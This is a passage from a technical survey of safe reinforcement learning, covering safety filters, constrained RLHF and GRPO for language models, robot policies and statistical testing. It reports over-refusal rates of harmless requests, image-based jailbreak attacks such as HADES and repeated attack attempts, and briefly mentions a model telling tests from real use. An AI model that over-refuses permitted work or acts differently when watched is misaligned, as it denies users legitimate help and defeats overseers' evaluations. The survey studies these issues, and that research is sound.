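$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1$$

If $h$ starts out positive, it stays at or above $\rho^t h(s_0)$, so it never becomes negative.

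Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a continuous-time version for systems whose velocity $v$ the policy controls directly. The condition is $\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$ for a chosen rate $\alpha$, and a proposal $v$ that violates it becomes

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

Let $h$ be the robot's distance from a wall and $\alpha$ be 2 per second. At 0.5 m from the wall, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s. At 0.1 m, the limit is 0.2 m/s.

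The formula assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A heavy robot with weak brakes may have no action that satisfies the condition, and then $h$ is not a valid barrier function. The designer has to find an $h$ for which such an action always exists, which Krasowski and colleagues describe as difficult, especially around moving obstacles.

The four techniques compare as follows:

| Technique | Input | Computation | Guarantee | Model needed |
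|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | State | Verify all actions, then let the policy choose among those that pass | The policy never picks an unverified action | One that can judge every action quickly |
| Replacement | State and proposal | Verify the proposal and substitute another action if it fails | The system never executes an unverified action | One that can judge a single action, plus a safe fallback |
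| Projection | State and proposal | Search for the nearest verified action | As for replacement, if the search always succeeds | Dynamics and safety conditions that an optimiser can handle |
| Barrier function | State and proposal | Correct the proposal just enough to slow the fall of $h$ | The state stays where $h \ge 0$ | A valid $h$ and the effect of each action on it |

Every guarantee in the table also requires the model to cover everything the real system can do, and the filter to observe the state within known error bounds. If the spill alarm is broken, the filter will let the robot into a wet corridor.

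### A benchmark of the three interventions

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five common learning algorithms with ten training runs each. The filtered learners never violated the safety limits, while the unfiltered ones kept violating them even after their performance had levelled off.

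On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection may have done worse partly because it puts the system on the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain on the next step. Several bad proposals in a row can then leave almost no choice. Small numerical errors also made some of projection's optimisation problems unsolvable. Masking works well when there are a few separate actions, but the continuous version requires the safe actions to form a box centred in the full range.

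The comparison is good evidence that a simple fallback can be competitive. It supports a general ranking only weakly, because it covers just two small tasks with the same kind of safe set.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a filter added at deployment can force safe but suboptimal behaviour. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this loss can be avoided if the filter is also present in training. They assume a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would leave the largest feasible set. A learner that treats this filter as part of the environment can reach the same return as the best policy that never violates the limit.

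They tested approximate filters on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by braking, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. With this filter, there were no violations in any of the five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network to estimate safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or plain SAC. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of both unfiltered methods.

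The theorem's guarantee covers the policy together with its filter, but not the policy alone. For example, while the corridor is closed, the robot's filter replaces "enter" with the long route, which returns −10. If the learner credits that result to its own proposal, its estimate for "enter" also becomes −10, so it doesn't learn to prefer the long route. If it credits the result to the executed action, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for the critic, the learner never corrects its estimate for "enter". A neural network may then generalise from deliveries with an open corridor, where entering is worth −6. In either case, the robot may enter a closed corridor once someone removes the filter.

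*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) observes that a policy-gradient learner without information about which actions were rejected updates its policy as if the policy itself had chosen the safe ones. The paper uses a differentiable filter so that the policy's gradient takes the filter's effect into account.

### Penalising interventions

A more common remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the filter acts. With a penalty of 1, the robot's estimate for entering a closed corridor drops to −11, so the long route has the higher estimate. Any positive penalty is enough, because the filter already prevents the robot from saving four steps by crossing. Without a filter, the penalty in the first section had to exceed 4.

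In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and beat the average of the unfiltered learners. But a penalty doesn't always help. On one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grids, learners with a penalty settled on a longer path than necessary, and only a learner with a ranked list of three actions and no penalty found the best path.

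Yang and colleagues measured directly what happens when the filter goes away. They trained policies to steer around obstacles in a simulated plane, with a barrier-function filter, a penalty for proposals that violated the barrier condition, both or neither. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
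| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The first two policies looked equally good with the filter in place, but when it was removed, the policy trained behind the filter alone did worse than one trained with no protection. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement, since the gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance. Training with the filter made a clearer difference when random disturbances affected the motion (91.7% against 87.6%), and it also prevented violations during training.

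Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid this way and ran it without a filter, partly because noisy sensors make a filter hard to use on the real robot. The robot avoided obstacles even when an operator's command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled. These were demonstrations, with no measured failure rate.

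*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* ends simulated training episodes early instead of applying a penalty. A conservative fallback policy takes over whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of the fallback's cost would reach the budget. When this happens in simulation, the episode ends and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected. The learner therefore learns to avoid takeovers wherever it can safely get more reward. On the real system, the fallback stays available, and the cost limit holds with high probability in every training episode.

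### Keeping or removing the filter

Researchers disagree about whether the filter is still needed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a designer may discard it once the policy is optimal, or keep it as a monitor. Alshiekh and colleagues hold that a filter that corrects proposed actions must stay active, even if training included penalties, because the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action. The navigation results support their view, since the best policy without a filter still failed in 73 of 1,000 environments.

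Two recent methods are designed for a filter that stays in place permanently. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy through the filter with no safety term in its reward, so that safety and return don't conflict within the same network. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and its policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections because those corrections disrupt their plans.

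A permanent filter also has to be trustworthy. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter with PPO, using a fixed penalty for each violation and a second penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This avoids writing a model by hand, but the filter is then another learned policy, and training with penalties alone guarantees no more about the filter than it did about the robot's policy.

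## Constrained training of language models and the robot policies built on them

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score has to cover everything people care about, and some of those things conflict. For example, the most complete answer to a request for a poison recipe is also the most harmful.

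The constrained version is a one-step CMDP in which the prompt $x$ is the state and the answer $y$ is the action. A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores helpfulness, a cost model $c(x,y)$ scores harm, and the average cost must not exceed a limit $\tau$.

Both scores are usually learned from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. The shift is harmless for a reward, but it would make a cost limit of zero meaningless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), who introduced this approach in *Safe RLHF*, therefore also asked annotators whether each answer was safe. Their cost model learns to give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative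 ones.

### The best policy under a cost limit

Training normally includes the KL penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here with weight $\beta$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost, the objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Now define the policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

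where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r - \lambda c$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. As with an ordinary KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model with reweighted probabilities, but the weights now depend on cost as well as reward. Each multiplier has only one best policy, so ties like the corridor robot's don't arise.

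Here is an invented prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reference | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.53$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 20% | 4% | 18% | 35% |
| Careful answer | 1 | −1 | 30% | 17% | 43% | 53% |
| Harmful answer | 2 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 39% | 12% |
| Average cost | | | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

With a limit of zero on the average cost, the right multiplier is 0.53, and the model still gives the harmful answer 39% of the time because the negative costs of the other two answers offset its positive cost. A larger multiplier makes the harmful answer rarer, but no finite multiplier reduces its probability to zero, because the formula multiplies that probability by a positive number. At $\lambda = 3$, the probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the model refuses 83% of the time.

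### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to ensure this, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. They trained the model using the multiplier method with PPO.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. Each round began with new answers, new human labels, and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the current model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons of helpfulness, the final model gained 364 Elo points over the original, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

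Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, to isolate its effect. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle weights, 1 and 2, also did worse than the multiplier. The comparison covered only the first round, and GPT-4 was the judge. The drop to 2.45% also reflects two further rounds of labels and attack prompts.

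Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of comparisons) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). The cost model classified answers as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. An error rate of about 15% is too high to confirm a harm rate of 2.45%, so that figure depends on the human labels.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive, and tracks the cost with a moving average.

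### Training on preferences directly

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) reduce these three models to two in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse, so that the policy's probabilities imply a reward. The constrained problem has an obstacle, because people compare answers for helpfulness and for harm, but nobody compares them by $r - \lambda c$. Du and colleagues first train a model $\pi_r$ on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. The difference in cost between two answers to the same prompt is then

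$$c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2 \mid x)}\Big]$$

The unknown $Z_\lambda(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both answers. Training adjusts the second model, $\pi_\lambda$, so that this difference matches people's harm comparisons.

In the theoretical analysis, the multiplier changes after each round, based on human safety labels for new answers. The loss of reward and the violation of the limit both shrink with more rounds and more data. As in several earlier methods, the guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all rounds.

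In practice, collecting labels during training is expensive, so the main experiments fixed the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a hand-set penalty again. A second version started from the model with a multiplier of 2 and adjusted it for less than an hour, using a cost model from the Safe RLHF team. Both versions beat all the other methods on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Du and colleagues report that the final Safe RLHF model did better on the Safe RLHF test prompts, but the scores came from that team's own reward and cost models, which may have helped it.

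### Setting the multiplier after training

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the limit when it writes an answer. They sample several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts and use the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ to estimate the average cost for any multiplier $\lambda$. This average can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, so a binary search can find the multiplier that just meets the limit.

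The system then generates $N$ answers to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, which only approximates the exponential formula. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but made the answers less helpful. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

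When GPT-4o-mini judged the selected answers instead, its harmlessness ratings hardly changed with the multiplier, even when the multiplier was zero. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. It is also possible that answers with lower scores from the cost model were only slightly less harmful.

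### Constrained GRPO

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

The obvious way to add constraints is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward and standardise the result. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this distorts the multipliers. The effective weight of cost $k$ becomes

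$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\mathrm{std}(c_k)}{\mathrm{std}(\text{combined reward})}$$

and the same factor applies to the main reward. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group, the cost has one of 0.5, and both have a weight of 0.5. The cost then counts five times as much as the reward. Changing one multiplier also changes the shared denominator, and with it every other weight.

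Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so that the multipliers act as intended. They acknowledge that the result no longer matches the original Lagrangian exactly. For example, rare violations gain weight. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 3.9, but if eight answers break it, the standardised cost of each of the eight is 1.

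They tested the method on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The constraints used indicator costs, as in the earlier work by Roy and colleagues, and required 99% compliance with each of three rules. On the real test scenes, which were difficult, separate standardisation raised the share of runs that stayed on the drivable area from 79% to 93%, compared with 89% for combined standardisation. It also had the highest overall driving score. However, its compliance with the three rules was 96%, 93% and 98.9%, so it missed all three targets, the last only narrowly.

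In a second test, models had to solve school mathematics problems with short reasoning, under a constraint on correctness. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of problems with separate standardisation and 73.1% with combined standardisation. PPO with a multiplier reached 89.1%, but it needs a critic. The method of Girgis and colleagues had a clearer advantage over PPO with the smaller models.

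### A refusal score that is too high

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, November 2026) shows that a learned cost can undermine the multiplier even when it ranks answers well. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model to decline harmful requests that combined images and text. Two constraints limited the model to helping with at most 10% of harmful requests and refusing at most 10% of harmless ones. The costs were probabilities from a separate 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for this task.

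On harmless requests, the average refusal probability from this scorer was 0.18, although the true rate was 0.02. The multiplier for refusals grows by half the apparent violation at each step, so it rose by about $0.5 \times (0.18 - 0.10) = 0.04$ per step. After 80 steps it was about 2.8, even though the model almost never refused a harmless request. The high multiplier pushed the model away from refusing in general and worked against the limit on harm.

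If the scorer's average is too high by $b$, the multiplier can settle only where the true rate equals $\epsilon - b$. Here that is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which no policy can reach, so the multiplier keeps rising until it hits its cap. If the scorer's average is far enough below the true rate, the limit appears to hold from the start and the multiplier drops to zero. Han deliberately produced both failures by distorting another scorer's outputs without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 drove both multipliers to their cap of 10. Cubing each probability switched both limits off and left harm at 12.2%, no better than training without the limits.

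Standard GRPO causes a second failure. On harmful requests, the reward is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. With the penalty, it becomes

$$1 - p - \lambda p = 1 - (1+\lambda)\,p$$

Standardising this within a group divides out the factor $1 + \lambda$, so the multiplier can grow without limit and without affecting the update. In the experiments, it rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while harm stayed high.

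To fix the first failure, Han labels a few hundred answers from an earlier training run and fits an increasing function that maps raw scores to actual rates. The penalty and the multiplier update use these calibrated scores. The base reward keeps the raw scores, because the fitted step function would give many different answers the same value. To fix the second failure, Han either uses the separate standardisation of Girgis and colleagues or skips the division by the standard deviation.

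The table gives the share of harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts that were not part of training, averaged over three runs:

| Scores used for the limits | Standardisation | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Combined | 8.9% |
| Raw | Separate | 7.6% |
| Calibrated | Combined | 10.2% |
| Calibrated | Separate | 4.8% |

The two repairs together cut harm almost by half, but either one alone had little or no effect. The repaired model refused 4% of 100 harmless test requests, compared with 1.3% under standard GRPO. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the harmless requests.

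### SafeDojo and robot arms

Vision-language-action models extend language models to robots, turning camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. A robot that learns by trial and error can break things, so *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trials into a world model, a network that predicts the video a sequence of actions would produce.

The robot policy proposes eight control steps at a time, and the world model predicts eight frames. One network scores the frames for progress on the task. Another uses the world model's current state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit on the average cost is 0.2. GRPO then compares 16 imagined runs, standardising progress scores and costs separately and combining them with a multiplier. The world model and the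 contact estimator learned from 1,500 simulated runs per group of tasks, half of which included collisions.

The simulated test, SafeLIBERO, places obstacles near the target object at Level I and along the robot's path at Level II. Training used only Level I. "Safe success" means that the robot finished the task without a collision:

| Method | Success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II |
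|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS (barrier-function filter) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA (constrained, no world model) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| WMPO (world model, no constraint) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo leads SafeVLA at Level I because it finishes more tasks. With both methods, about 17% of successful runs included a collision. At Level II, the two methods perform equally well. On a real robot, SafeDojo had the best averages over five tasks, with 76% success and 70% safe success, but these figures come from a modest number of trials.

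The limit is looser than it looks, because three steps of certain contact, with no risk at any other step, give a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the limit. The selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the limit, but the paper states that this does not establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint. The contact estimator's reported score, 91% to 97% depending on the tasks, measures only how well it ranks risky steps above safe ones, and Han's experiments show that the average can still be wrong when the ranking is good.

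The multiplier also had little time to adapt, because training took only 20 to 100 updates. Its starting value therefore mattered about as much as a fixed penalty weight would. On one task, the safe success rate was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

### What the limit covers

All these methods limit the average score that a learned model assigns to answers on a set of training prompts, but a chatbot's operator wants few or no harmful answers to the prompts that users will send.

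Calibration and indicator costs bring the average score closer to a rate of harmful behaviour, but the rate still depends on which judge is used to identify harm. One of Han's calibrated models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the test prompts according to a judge that was given only the text, which is within the 10% limit, but to 12.6% according to a judge that was also given the images. A human annotator who checked 200 answers agreed more closely with the text-only judge, although that judge missed 28% of the answers the annotator considered harmful.

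One possible response to errors in the cost model is to train the policy against a set of plausible cost models. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) optimise the policy for the worst objective in such a set and prove that their algorithms converge to a point where small changes no longer help. They tried one algorithm on safety training for a language model. The method protects only against errors that the designer included in the set.

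*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the offsetting in the three-answer example "safety compensation". It replaces the average limit with a stricter one that doesn't let safe answers make up for unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues describe a follow-up to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets its limit with high probability, but the limit still applies to a learned cost.

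None of this is guaranteed to hold for new prompts, especially if a model can tell tests from real use. On HADES, a benchmark whose attacks hide the harmful intent in optimised images, Han's repaired method reduced harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above the 10% limit. Users can also retry a failed attack. When the calibrated model chose its words at random, as chatbots usually do, 10.3% of the attacks on the main test set succeeded at least once in three tries.

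## Checking a trained policy by testing

Han's harm rates came from running finished models on prompts outside the training set. Constrained training also produces a curve of average cost, but the policy changes while those costs are recorded, so a curve that ends below the limit doesn't show that the final policy meets it. In the corridor robot's multiplier cycle, crossings average 20% over rounds 8 to 12, exactly the limit, yet the policy saved after round 12 crosses on every delivery.

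An estimate can also be too pessimistic. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, kept a running estimate of how often their learner stayed within its limit and compared it with separate tests of frozen policies. In a task where early policies often broke the limit, the running estimate was too pessimistic at first because it still counted violations by those earlier policies. They advise care with any estimate made during training, but tests of a fixed policy don't have this problem.

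Choosing the best of several training runs adds a second bias. Suppose a designer trains ten robots that all cross on 22% of trips, and looks at the last 100 deliveries of each run. Each run has a 37% chance of showing 20 crossings or fewer, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the designer keeps the run with the best curve, that curve will almost certainly meet the limit even though the policy doesn't. The remedy is to collect new episodes after choosing the policy, running it exactly as in deployment, with the same filter and the same rule for picking actions.

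### How many clean episodes are enough

If each episode independently violates the constraint with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest violation rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

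The robot that crosses on 20% of trips falls on 0.2% of all trips. To confirm with 95% confidence that its fall rate is no higher than 0.2%, the operator needs about 3/0.002 = 1,500 trips without a fall. But a robot with a fall rate of exactly 0.2% completes 1,500 trips without a fall only 5% of the time, so the test nearly always rejects it even though it meets the operator's limit. This problem is normal because the best constrained policy usually has a fall rate equal to the limit. To pass 95% of the time, the robot would need a fall rate of about 0.0034%, which means crossing on roughly one trip in 300.

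A longer test that tolerates a few falls is fairer to good policies. In each row below, a robot at the 0.2% limit passes 5% of the time:

| Falls allowed | Trips needed | Chance that a robot with a 0.1% fall rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% |
| 1 | 2,400 | 31% |
| 5 | 5,300 | 57% |
| 10 | 8,500 | 77% |

The designer has to choose the row before the test starts.

It can help to count a more common event that sometimes leads to the violation. The same 1,500 trips determine the crossing rate to within about 2 percentage points. If 1% of crossings end in a fall, the fall rate is known to within about 0.02 points. But the 1% figure has to come from other evidence, and it could be wrong for a robot that has learned to cross faster.

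For a limit on average cost, the usual upper bound is the sample mean $\bar c$ plus a margin that depends on the standard deviation $s$:

$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t$ is about 1.64 for 95% confidence in a large sample. For CVPO's earlier results on PointGoal (a mean of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 25.3 over 500 episodes), the upper bound is 26.8, which doesn't confirm the limit of 25. With the same mean and spread, confirmation would take about 173,000 episodes.

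All these numbers depend on the episodes being independent. If the floor stays wet or dry for a whole day, 1,500 trips on one dry day are closer to a single observation of the weather than to 1,500 separate tests.

### Several limits and repeated tests

If a designer reports upper bounds for five costs, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 25%. The standard correction divides the permitted error $\delta$ by the number of limits $k$. With five limits, each bound then needs 99% confidence, and the number of clean episodes required rises from $3/p$ to $4.6/p$, or 2,300 trips for the robot. The designer can use the same trips to test all five limits.

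Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use this correction in an algorithm that replaces a policy only if the new one passes the test for every cost. The correction is stricter than this algorithm needs, because a policy that breaks a limit must pass the test for that limit to be accepted. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, however many other tests there are.

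Repeated testing is the more serious problem. Suppose a designer tests a robot at the limit on 1,500 new trips and retrains it after each failed test, but each retrained robot is also at the limit. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%. The designer can keep this chance to at most $\delta$, however many tests are run, by allowing an error of $\delta/2$ on the first test, $\delta/4$ on the second and so on. This requires only moderately longer tests, since the tenth needs about 5,000 clean trips.

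Reusing the same test data also requires a correction. Berducci and Grosu's algorithm splits its data in two, trains on one part and tests on the other. If the candidate fails, the algorithm trains it further and tests it again on the same test data, for up to $L$ rounds. Their proof accounts for the number of limits but not for the number of rounds. Dividing $\delta$ by $L$ as well would repair the guarantee, because the test data is used only to decide when to stop training.

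### Updating the confidence after every episode

Belzner and Wirsing use a Bayesian test, which starts from a prior belief about the policy and updates it after each episode. Their prior treats every probability of meeting the constraint as equally plausible. After $s$ episodes that meet it and $v$ that violate it, the belief is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$. The confidence $c$ is the share of this distribution above the required probability. For a clean record of $n$ trips and a permitted fall rate of $\epsilon$, it has a simple form:

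$$c = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^{n+1}$$

For the robot, the confidence reaches 95% after 1,496 clean trips, almost the same number as before.

Testing stops when the confidence that the policy meets the requirement, or that it doesn't, reaches the chosen level. This rule fails for rare events. Under a uniform prior, a fall rate of 50% is as plausible as one of 0.1%, so after one trip without a fall the confidence that the robot breaks its limit is still 99.6%, and the rule rejects the policy. Belzner and Wirsing required only 85% or 90% of episodes to meet the constraint, at 98% confidence. Even so, a violation in the first episode is enough for rejection under the 90% requirement.

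A designer can instead start as if the robot had already made 345 clean trips, which gives the robot a 50% chance of meeting the limit. The robot then needs only about 1,150 clean trips to raise that chance to 95%. The difference of almost 350 trips comes entirely from the prior, so an inspector should ask how the designer chose that prior.

Checking after every trip also makes it easier to pass by luck. Suppose the operator lets a robot that falls once in its first 1,500 trips continue to about 2,400, when one fall would be acceptable. A robot exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions raise the chance more. The Bayesian confidence is correct on average over policies drawn from the prior, but it doesn't limit the error for each individual policy.

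During training, Belzner and Wirsing use the running confidence to balance return against cost. The return gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\max(0,\ c - c_{\text{req}})}{1 - c_{\text{req}}}$$

and the cost gets $1-w$. While the confidence is below the required level $c_{\text{req}}$, the learner only reduces cost. With a required confidence of 98%, a confidence of 99% gives the two equal weight.

In one experiment, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle closely but rarely touch it. Every 1,000 training episodes, Belzner and Wirsing froze the policy and tested it for up to 1,000 more episodes. The confidence from these tests rose as training continued, although some later policies still broke the requirement. A variant that used the raw share of successful episodes instead of the confidence was more cautious than necessary and earned a lower return. Belzner and Wirsing have no proof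 that the learning method converges.

### Returning a policy only if it passes

Thomas and colleagues built the test into the learning algorithm itself in 2019, and called such algorithms Seldonian. The user supplies a measure of unsafe behaviour and a permitted error $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the data into a training part and a safety part.
2. Train a candidate on the training part.
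3. Use the safety part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour, at confidence $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most $\delta$, whatever happens in step 2. Given that it returns a policy, however, the probability that the policy is unsafe can be higher than $\delta$. If training on some task always produced policies slightly over the limit, up to a fraction $\delta$ of them would pass the test, and all of those would be unsafe.

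*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this scheme to language models with a method called *HC-RLHF*. The method limits the average score from a learned cost model, as Safe RLHF does, and its safety test uses the upper bound on a mean given above. With 4,000 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of 5 (an invented figure) and $\delta = 0.1$, the measured average would have to be at least 0.1 below the limit. To make a pass likely, training adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost before comparing it with the limit.

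The researchers ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with 1,000 resampled training examples and $\delta = 0.1$. None returned an unsafe model. By the formula for clean records, 0 failures in 30 trials is just enough to confirm a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence, if the trials count as independent. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the trials are evidence that the stricter training target works, but not that the test rejects unsafe models.

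A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, but there was only one trial per limit. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% for HC-RLHF and 29% for Safe RLHF. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the safety data.

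### Estimating violations from another policy's data

Sometimes a designer wants to know a policy's violation rate before letting it act at all. Berducci and Grosu estimate it from episodes that an older policy $\pi$ recorded. They multiply the cost of each episode by a weight that expresses how much more likely the new policy $\pi'$ was to choose the same actions:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

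Suppose the old robot crossed on 5% of trips and the new one would cross on 20%. A recorded crossing then has a weight of 4, and a trip by the long route has a weight of 0.8/0.95 = 0.84. The old robot fell on 0.05% of trips, and counting each fall four times gives the correct rate for the new robot, 0.2%. The method works only if the old policy has taken every action the new one might take. If the old robot never crossed, its records can't be used to estimate how often the new one would fall while crossing.

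The weights average 1, but their spread grows with the number of choices in an episode. For $T$ independent choices of the same kind, the average squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = m^T, \qquad m = \sum_a \frac{\pi'(a)^2}{\pi(a)}$$

Here $m$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which comes to 1.47 for the robots. If an episode consists of ten deliveries, the average squared weight is about 48, so 1,000 recorded episodes give an estimate roughly as precise as 21 episodes from the new policy would. With 100 deliveries per episode, the average squared weight is about $7 \times 10^{16}$, and no realistic amount of data would be enough. If the old robot had crossed on 18% of trips instead of 5%, the average squared weight for 100 deliveries would be 1.3. The method therefore suits small changes to a policy.

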